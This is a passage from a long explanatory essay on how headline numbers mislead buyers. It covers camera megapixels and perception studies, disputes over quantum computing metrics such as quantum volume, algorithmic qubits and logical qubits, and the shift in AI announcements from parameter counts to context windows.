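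So "more pixels make worse pictures" is an overstatement, but it was closer to the truth for the pocket cameras of 2008 than for the expensive, large-sensor cameras used in all of these comparisons. Pocket cameras had tiny sensors, which collect so little light that the reading error matters more, and Reviewed noted that larger cameras suffered less from extra pixels. The pixels also have to be averaged at some stage, and JimK (2012), in *Noise vs resolution*, complained that photographers' developing programs did not let them choose how many pixels to combine.

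In the blog's second example, the pixel count stays the same while the sensor shrinks to a quarter of the area. Each pixel again collects 10,000 electrons and scores 100, but now there are no spare pixels to merge, so the loss is permanent. Around the time the first 5 megapixel pocket cameras came out, Luminous Landscape's *How Big is That Camera’s Engine?* made the same point with two Canon models that both had about 4 megapixels. The professional one had pixels 12 times larger. By the formula, its signal-to-noise ratio would be about 3.5 times as high in the same light, which a buyer could not learn from the megapixel count.

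### What viewers saw

Noise is only a proxy for image quality, since a viewer may not mind a few speckles. In *Impact of Camera Pixel Count and Monitor Resolution Perceptual Image Quality*, Saad, Pinson and colleagues (2015) from Intel, the US telecommunications agency NTIA and Ghent University in Belgium asked viewers directly. They photographed the same scenes with 23 cameras, from a 1 megapixel phone to a 20 megapixel DSLR (a bulky camera with interchangeable lenses), using automatic settings and no tripod, as most people do.

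The experiment used 18 of 69 scenes, including portraits, mountains, a car park at night and a plate of sushi. At three laboratories, 53 people who were not imaging experts rated the photos from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Each photo filled a 28-inch monitor set to either HD or 4K. Average scores from the three laboratories agreed closely, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.95.

The researchers then averaged each camera's scores and compared the averages with the cameras' features. The R² columns give the share of the variation in scores that a straight line accounts for.

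| Feature | Correlation, 2000–06 cameras | R², 2000–06 | Correlation, 2011–14 cameras | R², 2011–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel count | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.670 | 0.448 |
| Sensor size | 0.305 | 0.093 | 0.644 | 0.415 |
| Camera type | 0.606 | 0.367 | 0.554 | 0.306 |

Pixel count accounted for nearly all the differences between the old cameras and less than half of those between the newer ones. This is weak evidence of decoupling, because the 0.988 for the old cameras is unreliable. Only six of the cameras were old, and three of those were obsolete 1 megapixel models that took bad pictures. A straight line will fit well through a cluster of bad cameras and a few better ones, almost regardless of what the better ones are like. Saad and colleagues call the old-camera analysis suspect for this reason. The newer figure is also imprecise, because with only 17 cameras a standard calculation puts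 the true correlation anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9.

The range of cameras also changed. Every newer camera had at least 4 megapixels, more than enough to fill an HD screen, while a 1 megapixel photo had to be stretched. Removing the stretched photos from any sample will lower the correlation with pixel count, even if cameras and marketing stay the same. Statisticians call this range restriction and treat it as a nuisance, but here it is also part of the explanation, because the megapixel lost much of its meaning when ordinary cameras passed what ordinary screens could show. Unlike in Goodhart's law, a number can lose its usefulness this way without anyone gaming it.

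Pixel count was also mixed up with sensor size. Among the newer cameras the two shared 35% of their variation (a correlation of about 0.59, taking bigger sensors to have more pixels). From the published figures one can estimate how much they explain together:

$$R^2=\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2-2\,r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}=\frac{0.670^2+0.644^2-2(0.670)(0.644)(0.59)}{1-0.35}\approx 0.54$$

Here $r_1$ is the correlation of quality with pixel count, $r_2$ the correlation of quality with sensor size, and $r_{12}$ the correlation between pixel count and sensor size. Sensor size alone explains 41.5% of the variance in quality, and adding pixel count explains about 13 percentage points more. Adding sensor size to pixel count explains about 9 points more. The two share the rest of the explained variance, about a third of the total, and these data can't divide it between them.

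Even so, the newer cameras with more megapixels took better pictures on average. An 18-megapixel camera scored about 1.0 point higher than a 5-megapixel one on the five-point scale, a wider gap than the 0.67 between DSLRs and mobile devices. Choosing a camera by megapixels alone in 2014 would have worked better than choosing at random.

The extra pixels probably earned only a small part of that point. An HD monitor has 2 million pixels, so it can't show most of the pixels in an 18 megapixel photo or more than half of those in a 5 megapixel one. If viewers had been responding to fine detail, the 4K monitor should have changed the scores a good deal. But scores on the two monitors correlated at 0.979, and 4K added 0.2 points to the better photos and nothing measurable to the worse ones. Extra pixels do help somewhat even on a small screen, because each camera pixel usually records only one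 color and software fills in the others. But most of the gap more likely came from other things that makers put into high-megapixel cameras, such as bigger sensors or better lenses. The megapixel count was a rough indicator of a good camera, and a maker could raise it without improving the rest.

A companion paper by Saad, Pinson and colleagues, *Image Quality of Experience*, shows that ratings depended heavily on factors spec sheets don't list. One DSLR's portrait scored 4.5 with its automatic flash and 1.3 without it, a difference three times the gap between 18 and 5 megapixels. One phone scored higher without flash, at 3.7 versus 3.0.

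The researchers also showed people 20 photos and asked which of four kinds of device had taken each, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. People recognized 41% of the phone photos but only 33% of the DSLR photos, and they mistook 19% of the DSLR photos for phone photos. They expected a bigger drop in quality from DSLR to phone than their own ratings showed. When they explained their ratings in their own words, they mostly mentioned sharpness or detail, lighting, and color. Of these, megapixels can directly help with sharpness or detail.

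### Numbers on the label

If megapixels were a rough guide to quality, some trust in them was reasonable, but people may have trusted them too much. *Specification Seeking* (Hsee, Yang and colleagues, 2009) reports five studies of how people use numbers like these. In the camera study, described in Time's *Swaying Shoppers*, people chose between camera A, which took sharper photos, and camera B, which took more vivid ones. They saw a sample from each and were told they would never print anything larger than the sample. Only 26% chose A, but 75% did in another group that was also told A had 4 megapixels and B had 2.

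The researchers edited one photo into a sharper version and a more vivid one instead of using two cameras, according to Mind Hacks' *False advertising statistics effective, say 9 out of 10 cats* (2008). Everyone saw the same two pictures, and showing the numbers tripled the share who picked the sharper one.

A third version described the resolution as the number of dots along the diagonal, about 2,900 for camera A, and 51% of participants preferred A. The diagonal grows with the square root of the pixel count, so a camera with twice the megapixels has only 1.41 times as many diagonal dots. Both descriptions are accurate for the same two cameras, but people seem to have responded to the ratio between the two numbers, which would explain why camera makers never advertised the diagonal.

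The study was small. Psychiatry Fun's *Dazzled by digits* (2008) reports 112 students, or about 37 per version if they were split evenly. The jump from 26% to 75% is far too large to be chance in groups of that size. The difference between 75% and 51% is less certain, because chance alone could easily produce gaps of up to 20 points.

The students' choice is also defensible, because a maker that fits more pixels may well fit a better lens too, and the 2015 ratings suggest that this was a fair bet even a few years later. Two more studies addressed this possibility by using numbers that gave no such hint. In one, 57% of people chose a softer towel over a better-looking one. Others first drew a circle for each towel, larger for softer, and estimated the circles' areas. Of these, 83% chose the softer towel, although the only numbers they had were their own estimates. Drawing the circles made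 people think about softness, so attention may account for some of that shift.

The other study used sesame oil and an invented scale of aroma, the Xiangdu index. Psychiatry Fun writes that participants knew the index gave only the rank order of the oils, while CBS News' *Study* reports that the researchers warned them it was meaningless. The index still swayed them. Hsee and colleagues describe the numbers in these results as ones that "the respondents themselves deem uninformative".

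The last two studies, with mobile phones and potato crisps, compared what people chose with what they liked. People who learned which crisps were thicker before planning how much of each to eat tended to plan on eating more of the thicker ones. People who tasted both first paid much less attention to the thickness figures. Psychiatry Fun concludes that specifications do not influence enjoyment at all, but the paper claims only that liking is more stable than choice and less influenced by numbers.

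The megapixel count mostly influenced which camera people bought, without changing how much they enjoyed their photos. Hsee advised buyers to try products rather than compare figures, and to remember that they won't have a rival camera to compare with after the purchase.

### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody seems to have rerun the camera study itself, although its finding is well known. The nearest thing to a replication tests a related idea of Hsee's, that people who compare two options side by side expect a numerical difference between them to matter more to their happiness than people who consider only one. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* repeated that work with 824 online participants and found the same pattern in the first of its two studies. Camera buyers compare models side by side in a shop, but they no longer make that comparison once they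 own one.

The strongest modern support comes from Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*. They ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people, and registered their plans in advance to avoid choosing a favorable analysis afterwards. Participants chose between two options, each better than the other on one quality. Everyone got the same information, but the researchers randomly chose which quality to show as a number and which to show as words, symbols or a bar. The table gives the share of people who chose the first option in five of the experiments.

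| The option | Its strong point given as a number | Its weak point given as a number |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with a better rating and a higher price | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with better management grades, worse calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site with better connections, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee more likely to advance, less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker with a better math score, worse at angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |

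In the experiment in the last row, participants earned a bonus that depended on how well their chosen worker did in a trivia game. Math scores predicted trivia performance better than angle scores did, and people who saw the angle scores as numbers earned 6% less. Effects of 12 to 22 points are much smaller than the 49 points in the camera study. The designs differ, because Hsee's group added a number where Chang's group translated one, but small studies with striking results often overstate an effect. My rough guess is that a repeat of the camera study would find a real but smaller effect.

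### How the megapixel survived

Chang and colleagues' employee experiment also suggests that megapixels might have had less influence on buyers if a camera's other qualities had also been given as numbers, or if none had. When both of an employee's qualities appeared as numbers, 27.9% of people chose the employee more likely to advance. When both appeared in words, 32.7% did, a difference that could be due to chance. The distortion came from giving a number for only one quality. Someone choosing between an AI model with a higher benchmark score and one whose answers they like better is in a similar position, though none of these experiments involved AI.

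The testing company DxO publishes a second number for cameras, a sensor score. According to Luminous Landscape, the score essentially measures noise in different lighting and leaves out resolution and lens sharpness. But it applied to high-end cameras, so it was little help to someone buying a pocket camera with "12 megapixels" printed on the box.

Reviewers had warned buyers early. In *How Big is That Camera's Engine?*, Michael Reichmann of Luminous Landscape compared megapixels to horsepower and wrote that nobody could compare two cameras on the count alone. Studio cameras costing over $20,000 used 6 megapixel chips and made excellent 30 by 40 inch prints. Consumer Reports was still arguing against the "megapixel myth" when Hasselblad launched a 50 megapixel camera for nearly $9,000. In the magazine's lab tests, a $650 Canon with 13 megapixels was among the highest scorers, a few points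 ahead of a $1,400 Nikon with 24. The magazine chose its examples to make a point, so they show that a camera with fewer megapixels can win, but the 2015 ratings are better evidence of how often that happens.

The companies that attacked clock speed were losing on it, but Canon, a leading seller of high-megapixel cameras, played down megapixels while raising its own count. In the 2008 article, Canon's director of media relations, Chuck Westfall, called the count "a far less important issue", yet Canon's new Rebel XSi had 12.2 megapixels, up from 10.1 in the previous model. "If we go lower than 10 megapixels, we're perceived as behind the curve," Westfall explained. Winston, Canon's other spokesman, admitted that the industry had given buyers a number to judge by and could not take it back.

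Casio sold a $999 camera with only 6 megapixels that year because it wanted 60 frames per second, and the Sony chip inside could reach that speed only at 6 megapixels. Casio's training manager said professionals liked the low noise.

HTC made a more deliberate attempt in 2013 with its flagship phone, the HTC One, which had a 4 megapixel camera when rival phones had 13. HTC advertised the camera's 2-micron pixels as "UltraPixels". The sensor was about the same size as its rivals', so by the averaging argument the phone took slightly better pictures in the dark but captured less detail in brighter light. Two years later, HTC's flagship had a 20 megapixel main camera.

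Heat eventually stopped the clock speed race, but nothing comparable stopped the megapixel race. Extra pixels take up storage and slow a camera down, but cheaper memory and faster chips kept reducing both problems. Merging pixels also removed most of the added noise. Phone makers now sell 200-megapixel cameras that normally combine each block of 16 pixels into one. This is the same averaging as before, and it raises the signal-to-noise ratio of each final dot about fourfold. In bright light, the owner can switch to the full count to crop tightly or zoom in. Otherwise the phone saves photos of about 12 megapixels, which by Winston's figures is still more than a 13 by 19 inch print needs.

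## Qubit counts: a number disputed by the companies that use it

Megapixel counts still helped sell cameras long after Canon's own spokesmen had played them down. Makers of quantum computers began criticizing their main number, the qubit count, at a much earlier stage, before the machines were widely useful. They have since promoted several replacements, and rivals or scientists have objected to each one.

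### What a qubit count leaves out

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can also be in a blend of the two, and measuring it gives 0 or 1 at random, with odds that depend on the blend. Describing n qubits together takes 2ⁿ numbers, one for each possible string of 0s and 1s. For 50 qubits that is about a quadrillion numbers, so even a modest quantum computer that works well is hard to simulate on an ordinary computer.

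A quantum program, or circuit, is a sequence of gates, operations that each change one or two qubits. Two-qubit gates link qubits so that the state of one depends on the other, and on most machines they cause most of the errors. If the gate error, the chance that a gate goes wrong, is 1%, a circuit of 100 gates runs cleanly 37% of the time, and a circuit of 1,000 gates about once in 23,000 runs. A machine with 1,000 qubits can't do much with all of them at once at that error rate. Applying a single gate to each pair of qubits takes 500 gates, which leaves less than a 1% chance of a clean run.

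In *Validating quantum computers using randomized model circuits* (2018), Cross, Bishop and colleagues at IBM showed the effect by running the same kind of test on four of the company's own machines. The 5-qubit machine passed at a size of two qubits, but the 16-qubit machine failed even at that size. One 20-qubit machine reached three qubits and another reached four. Simulations that used the machines' average gate errors performed clearly better than the machines did, so measuring each gate separately was not enough to predict the results.

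In *Every Quantum Vendor Measures Progress Differently. That's the Point* (2026), Marin Ivezic, a consultant who once worked at IBM, describes three different sets of qubit figures for one family of IBM chips. An April 2025 roadmap promised 360 qubits in 2026, whereas a July 2026 article listed 120 "programmable" ones. The first figure covered several connected chips, and the second left out qubit-like parts that only support the others. IBM had also delayed by a year its target of 1,000 connected qubits, and the new wording made the delay harder to spot.

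### Quantum volume, step by step

IBM's answer was quantum volume, which it introduced in 2017 and defined precisely in the 2018 paper. The tester picks a size n and builds random circuits of n qubits and n layers. Each layer pairs the qubits at random and applies a random two-qubit operation to each pair. An ordinary computer calculates how likely each output string should be and marks the likelier half, the "heavy" outputs. The quantum computer then runs the circuits many times and passes if heavy outputs make up more than two thirds of its results, by a clear statistical margin. The score is 2ⁿ for the largest n that passes.

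A short calculation shows how the score depends on gate error. Each layer has n/2 pairs and there are n layers, so a circuit contains about n²/2 two-qubit operations. Suppose each goes wrong with probability p, any qubit can interact directly with any other (full connectivity), and there is no other noise. The chance F of a run without errors is then

$$F=(1-p)^{n^2/2}\approx e^{-pn^2/2}$$

A clean run gives a heavy output about 85% of the time, or more exactly (1 + ln 2)/2 = 0.847. It is not 100%, because a perfect machine should also produce the less likely strings now and then. After an error the output is close to random, so it is heavy half the time. Passing therefore requires

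$$0.847F+0.5(1-F)>\tfrac{2}{3},\qquad\text{so}\qquad F>0.481$$

Putting the two together gives pn²/2 < 0.732, and

$$n<\sqrt{\frac{1.46}{p}}$$

A 1,000-qubit machine with 1% error passes the test on up to 12 qubits, for a quantum volume of 2¹², or 4,096. A 50-qubit machine with 0.1% error passes on up to 38, for a volume of about 275 billion. The smaller machine scores about 67 million times higher, and the larger machine's other 988 qubits add nothing to its score.

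Real scores are lower, because a random two-qubit operation takes up to three hardware gates. If each gate has error p, the operation has an error of about 3p, which lowers the two machines' scores to about 7 and 22. This version of the formula agrees well with simulations by Cross and colleagues, in which a machine with full connectivity needed an error of 0.32% to pass at 12 qubits. The formula gives 12.3 at that error.

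Software can cut the number of gates. In *Re-examining the quantum volume test*, a study from the quantum computer maker Quantinuum, Baldwin, Mayer and colleagues (2021) found that known shortcuts halve the gates at four qubits but save only about 15% at twenty. According to *A Race Track Trapped-Ion Quantum Processor* (2023), Quantinuum's H2 machine used an average of 296 two-qubit gates per circuit when it passed the test at 16 qubits. Without shortcuts, each circuit would have needed 384. Heavy outputs made up 68.2% of the results. The following year, Quantinuum gave the machine's gate error as 0.184%. At that error rate, the calculation above predicts about 70% heavy outputs. Other kinds of error could easily account for the two-point difference.

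That pass also depended on the method used to calculate the margin of error. IBM's original formula puts a margin of 2√(h(1−h)/c) around the result, where h is the share of heavy outputs and c is the number of circuits. With 200 circuits the margin is 6.6 percentage points, so 68.2% would have failed, and H2 would have needed about 3,700 circuits to pass. Quantinuum used a newer method with a narrower margin. Baldwin and colleagues had shown that IBM's margin was wider than its stated confidence required, so the change was fair, but it means that two published volumes can be based on different amounts of testing.

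### The case against one score

In March 2020 Honeywell, whose quantum division later became part of Quantinuum, announced that it would soon have the world's most powerful quantum computer, as measured by quantum volume. A journalist asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson why the measure mattered. In *Turn down the quantum volume*, Aaronson recalls having to answer that he didn't know whether it did. But the measure's two-thirds test came from his own work with Lijie Chen, and he agreed that a qubit count alone is meaningless.

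Aaronson compared quantum volume to the h-index, the largest h such that a researcher has published h papers with at least h citations each. The h-index also combines several measures into one number, and he blamed it for spoiling academic hiring once universities began to use it as a target. Honeywell's planned machine would run six layers of gates on six qubits. An ordinary computer can simulate that by tracking 2⁶ = 64 numbers, so a laptop could do anything the "most powerful" machine could. Aaronson wanted companies to publish all their specs instead, including the worst one and what stops the machine from growing.

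One reader of the blog defended quantum volume as the metric least open to hype, and argued that connectivity, depth and accuracy matter far more than beating ordinary computers at some task. Another, an analyst who had written about Honeywell for Forbes, compared it to gas mileage, which people use without understanding engines. Aaronson replied that drivers know that gas mileage means how many miles they can expect from a gallon, whereas he'd had to look up the definition of quantum volume again to write the post. Another reader suspected that 2ⁿ was chosen over n for marketing, since multiplying a score by ten sounds better than adding about three usable qubits.

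In September 2025 Quantinuum reported a quantum volume of 2²⁵, about 33.5 million, which it described as more than 16,000 times its nearest competitor's. Since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, that lead means passing the benchmark's test at 25 qubits rather than 11.

The worry about Goodhart's law looks weaker in hindsight, because the machines got better as companies pursued higher scores. By the three-gate formula, going from 6 qubits to 25 takes gates about 17 times more accurate, and accurate gates help with nearly anything a quantum computer might do. But quantum volume has no obvious connection to specific applications, as *Estimating the Power of a Quantum Computer* (2025) notes. The paper proposes tests with several circuit shapes rather than only square ones.

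*Clifford Volume and Free Fermion Volume* (2025) lists this among three weaknesses. Another is that an ordinary computer must calculate the right answers, which becomes impossible for large circuits. Baldwin and colleagues put the practical limit at about 30 qubits and called it "a good problem to have", because a machine that outgrows the test has done something ordinary computers can't. The third is a bias toward machines with dense connections. On a square grid, only neighboring qubits can interact, so the machine needs extra gates to move qubits next to each other. In IBM's simulations, a grid needed an error of 0.15% to pass at 12 qubits, about half what a fully connected machine could tolerate.

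IBM builds chips on which only nearby qubits interact. Cross and colleagues said openly that the quantum volume test would benefit trapped-ion machines, which hold charged atoms in electric fields and let any pair interact. So IBM asked the whole field to adopt a number that favored its rivals' hardware. Intel did nothing comparable with clock speed. IBM later lost enthusiasm for quantum volume, and its July 2026 guide to measuring quantum computers leaves it out.

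### Algorithmic qubits

IonQ, another maker of trapped-ion machines, used its own measure, algorithmic qubits, which it defined precisely in 2022 after using a rough version for some time. IonQ's *Algorithmic Qubits* argues that the industry falls back on qubit counts because a single number is easy to compare, so it needs a good one. The company wrote that customers and investors mostly ask "what can it do?" rather than what the specs are. It considered random circuits a poor guide to what a machine can do because useful programs produce structured answers. It compared this to video, where nearly all possible patterns of pixels are static, and streaming services can compress films several hundredfold because real images make up a tiny part of the possibilities.

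The test takes circuits from known algorithms and charts each by its number of qubits and two-qubit gates. A circuit passes if its fidelity, a measure of how closely the machine's output probabilities match the ideal ones, is above 1/e, or 37%. The score, written #AQ, is the largest n for which every circuit with up to n qubits and n² two-qubit gates passes. IonQ's Aria scored 20, which covers circuits of about 400 gates. IonQ published the rules and code, promised regular new versions like those of the SPEC processor tests, and admitted that a single number would always miss something.

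IonQ's rules for algorithmic qubits also allow software to shorten the circuits and clean up the results. Companies must disclose the final gate count and any clean-up method, and may not tune the software to a particular test. Quantinuum's *Debunking algorithmic qubits* (2024) criticized this, pointing out that the industry test suite from which IonQ took its circuits forbids both shortening the circuits and cleaning up the results.

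The first complaint concerns compilation, the step that translates a circuit into hardware gates. The largest phase-estimation circuit needed for a score of 32 has 992 two-qubit gates as written, and free software reduces it to 141. IonQ's Forte had a gate error of about 0.65%. At that rate, 992 gates would run without error about once in 650 tries, but 141 gates would do so 40% of the time, just above the pass mark. Quantinuum says the reduction comes from the way the tests were built and would often not occur in real applications. If so, anyone who reads "32" as "about 1,000 gates" would expect far too much of the machine.

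The second is plurality voting. The machine runs many versions of the same circuit, each on a different arrangement of physical qubits, and the software reports the answer that comes up most often. Suppose the 992-gate circuit has one right answer, which appears about four times in 2,500 runs. If the errors scatter the other runs evenly over four billion possible strings, hardly any wrong answer appears twice, so the right one wins. With twice as many gates, the right answer would appear about once in 400,000 runs, and the vote would fail. Voting also does little for a program whose correct output is a broad spread of strings.

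Using IonQ's published data, Quantinuum calculated that Forte scored 9 with compilation but no voting, against 26 for its own H2. IonQ's peer-reviewed paper, *Benchmarking a trapped-ion quantum computer with 30 qubits*, reports 29 for Forte. Voting narrowed the gap, but H2 still led. So Quantinuum was ahead on the metric it criticized, unlike AMD and Apple, which trailed on clock speed, and it was mainly defending the size of its lead.

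Quantinuum had an interest in the dispute because it holds the record for quantum volume, but anyone with the software can check the gate counts. Its favorite test also allows shortcuts, but they save about 15% to 20% on large circuits rather than 86%. IonQ's best reply is that customers get the whole system, and that Aria applies its clean-up method by default. That is a fair point for a customer whose program has one right answer and is about as long as the tests. But the test results are a poor guide to how the machine will handle longer programs, which most of the hoped-for uses need.

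IonQ reached #AQ 64 in September 2025, three months early, and said it would also start reporting other measures, according to The Quantum Insider's *IonQ Reports Achieving Quantum Performance Milestone Three Months Ahead of Schedule* (2025). IonQ's *Quantum Benchmarking* page had earlier described #AQ as a benchmark "that measures what matters most." By April 2026 the company was promoting thirteen tests.

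IonQ's *Beyond Qubit Counts* (2026) models its thirteen tests on MLPerf, the standard speed tests for AI hardware. They record how long a system takes to reach an answer of a set quality, and how much energy it uses. For calculating molecular energies, IonQ published a target that nobody in the industry meets, and conceded that faster machines have the advantage on that kind of problem. In an optimization test, IonQ's Forte took 34 seconds and a leading superconducting machine took 512, about 15 times as long. The consultancy Kearney checked the results for IonQ. Three weeks later, IonQ's chief executive still gave investors one large number, saying on a call transcribed by MarketBeat (2026) that its machines were "up to 10,000x faster" on key algorithms.

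### Logical qubits

The latest headline number is the count of logical qubits. A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits that together store one qubit of information. Extra qubits check whether members of the group are still consistent with each other, without revealing the information they store. This indirect check is needed because physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, so the machine can't make copies and take a majority vote. A program called a decoder uses any mismatches to work out where an error probably happened, so that the machine can undo it. If the physical qubits are accurate enough, larger groups have fewer errors.

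Logical qubits are a much better thing to count than physical ones, since useful programs need billions of operations and no physical gate comes close to the accuracy they require. But each company chooses how many physical qubits make up a logical one. A code's distance is the number of simultaneous errors it takes to get past its checks. At distance 2, the machine can detect any single error but can't locate it, so it has to discard the run. At distance 3, it can correct a single error. Greater distances correct more errors but use more physical qubits. The table compares recent announcements.

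| Who | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Physical per logical | Limits of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum, Helios machine | 48 | 98 | 2 | Threw away runs with detected errors |
| Infleqtion | 30 | 80 | 2.7 | Code can only detect errors |
| QuEra | 96 | 448 | 4.7 | Count alone leaves out the error rate |
| Quantinuum and JPMorganChase | 12 | 97 | 8 | Whole computation not shown to be protected |
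| Quantinuum, Helios machine | 1 | 73 | 73 | Stored information, no calculation |

The Infleqtion figures come from Ivezic's *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (2026) and the JPMorganChase figures from Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The last row is a record failure rate, which Hughes's *A new record in quantum error correction* (2026) reports as 0.0005% and Naru News' *What is a logical qubit* explains as one error in about 200,000 rounds of checking. The first and last rows describe the same machine, so Quantinuum can truthfully say that Helios has 48 logical qubits or that it has one with a very low error rate.

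Throwing away bad runs works only for short programs. If half the runs survive a circuit, about one in a thousand survives a circuit ten times as long. A logical-qubit count from an experiment that discards runs is therefore a poor guide to how the machine would handle a long program.

Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, propose a stricter definition. The machine must correct errors repeatedly while it computes, support every type of operation, and react to errors in real time. Adding physical qubits must lower the error rate predictably, and there must be a credible way to build hundreds or thousands more. They put the minimum for usefulness at over 100 logical qubits with an error rate around one in ten billion. Helios's best logical qubit makes errors about 50,000 times as often, although the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

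Troyer and Nayak work at Microsoft, which, by Ivezic's account, has yet to score its own hardware on a measure it introduced in 2023 (reliable quantum operations per second). A tough definition does the company little harm for now. Still, a rival could test the first three conditions, and only the "credible" path to more qubits is a matter of opinion. Troyer and colleagues also tell readers what to ask about a new result, such as how many rounds of correction it ran.

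IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had used 70 logical qubits to produce random samples that ordinary computers reportedly could not feasibly generate. They ran 2,415 two-qubit operations in about 15 minutes, with effective error rates a tenth of the physical ones. IBM called this one of the largest demonstrations of error correction, but the benefit it describes in detail is that the circuit's structure let the team detect errors. The achievement is real, but IBM's 70 logical qubits can't be compared directly with QuEra's 96.

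### Every company picks its own scoreboard

Ivezic compares the companies' numbers and concludes that each promotes the one on which its own design looks best.

| Company | Type of machine | Number it stresses | Why it suits the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Superconducting chips | Programmable qubits, reliable operations, circuits per second | Its chips are fast |
| Quantinuum | Trapped ions | Quantum volume | Very accurate gates, few qubits |
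| IonQ | Trapped ions | #AQ, then time to a good answer | Accuracy and software both count |
| QuEra | Neutral atoms | Logical qubits | Many atoms to group together |
| Google | Superconducting chips | Errors falling as the group grows | Strong result on a 105-qubit chip |

Which quantum computer is faster can depend on how speed is defined. IBM's *How to measure the performance of a quantum computer* recommends counting circuits per second, and IBM advertises that its newest chip, Nighthawk r2, runs more than 100,000, 25 times as many as its earlier machines. IonQ times how long a machine takes to get a good answer. A machine that makes more errors has to repeat its work more often, so it can run more circuits per second and still take longer to get a good answer. IonQ's measure is closer to what a customer wants, as long as the customer's problem is among the thirteen.

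As Ivezic says, none of this required anyone to lie. Quantum metrics are also harder to check than those in the clock speed race. Someone who doubted the Pentium 4 in 2000 could run Word on it, and people could check disputable performance ratings such as AMD's against programs they already used. Quantum computers have few commercial uses, so nobody can settle whether quantum volume or #AQ is the better proxy by looking at what customers get. Each company's argument for its own number therefore rests on a forecast of what will matter later, and several of those forecasts are plausible.

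Qubit counts also have a different audience from consumer specs, made up of researchers, large companies running trials, governments and investors. Researchers can read a paper's appendix, which may be why criticism came so early. Investors often can't, and they matter more now that IonQ and Quantinuum, which listed in June 2026, are both publicly traded. Ivezic worries most about defense planners, who need to know when a quantum computer could break common encryption. One 2025 estimate is that this would take about 1,500 logical qubits made from almost 900,000 physical ones, or nearly 600 for each. A planner who sees "96 logical qubits" and concludes that the work is 6% done would be badly wrong.

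### Testers with no machine to sell

The most serious outside check is the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, run by the US defense research agency DARPA. Since mid-2024 it has assessed whether any company can, by 2033, build a machine whose results are worth more than they cost to produce. DARPA sets no qubit target. A company can receive up to $1 million to describe its design, then up to $15 million to write a detailed plan that covers the risks. In the final stage, worth up to $300 million, the government checks whether the machine would work as designed. IBM (2026) says independent experts test the hardware as well as the plans.

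Stanciuc (2026), in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*, reports that Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ entered the final stage of DARPA's evaluation in October 2026. Microsoft and PsiQuantum were already there. Quantinuum and QuEra, which have some of the highest scores on the other measures, are in the second stage. The stages are not a ranking, since DARPA judges each company separately and its list shows only current contracts. They could easily be mistaken for one, though, and IBM issued a press release about its promotion. DARPA has promised to share its findings with other parts of the US government, so customers and investors may have little more than the stage number to go on.

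Some groups are working toward a common standard. The Quantum Economic Development Consortium, an industry group, maintains the open tests that IonQ borrowed from, and a European standards committee has a working group on quantum computing. According to Ivezic, no independently audited set of tests has yet been adopted as the one that everyone reports. Researchers also keep adding tests. *Clifford Volume and Free Fermion Volume* proposes two more, and *A Review and Collection of Metrics and Benchmarks for Quantum Computers* (2025) catalogues existing ones.

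DARPA began as a skeptic, but after evaluating 20 companies, it now considers it likely that someone will build a useful quantum computer by 2033, according to its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026). It can't yet tell which team will succeed, even though it has far more information than the headline numbers provide.

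## The numbers in AI announcements, from parameter counts to benchmark scores

DARPA's evaluators can question a quantum company's engineers and inspect its hardware, but most people comparing AI models have to start with what each company published on launch day. Those announcements, going back to 2020, show which number each company put first and when it switched to another.

### Parameter counts

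A language model is a very large formula that predicts the next token, a chunk of text about three quarters of a word long. Training adjusts the numbers in the formula, called parameters, to improve its predictions. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest comparable model. Bigger models predicted better and parameter counts were easy to compare, so companies led their announcements with the count. Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion parameters in October 2021, DeepMind one with 280 billion in December, and Google one with 540 billion the following April.

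DeepMind undercut the number three months after its own announcement. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues asked how best to spend a fixed computing budget. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly

$$C\approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations, so a company that doubles the parameters on the same budget has to halve the text. The researchers trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

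$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

No amount of training removes the 1.69. The other terms are penalties for too few parameters and too little training text. The formulas give these figures for Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and a new model called Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Penalty for size | Penalty for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
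| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 |

Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher, which hurts its performance a little, but it was trained on more text, which helps much more. On MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. For two years, developers had added parameters while still training on about 300 billion tokens of text, much as Intel raised clock frequency while letting the work done per cycle fall.

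The parameter count disappeared from most launches within about a year, but Chinchilla was probably not the only reason. Google advertised its 540-billion-parameter model, PaLM, a few days after the paper came out, though Chan reports a general view that PaLM was worse for most purposes than an earlier OpenAI model. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the size, citing competition and safety. Makers of models that anyone can download still give the count, since users could work it out for themselves.

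### Context windows

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. GPT-3 accepted about 2,000 tokens. Google offered a million in early 2024, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a million, roughly 750,000 words, for Anthropic's newest model. This is another input metric, because a model can accept a long text without making good use of it.

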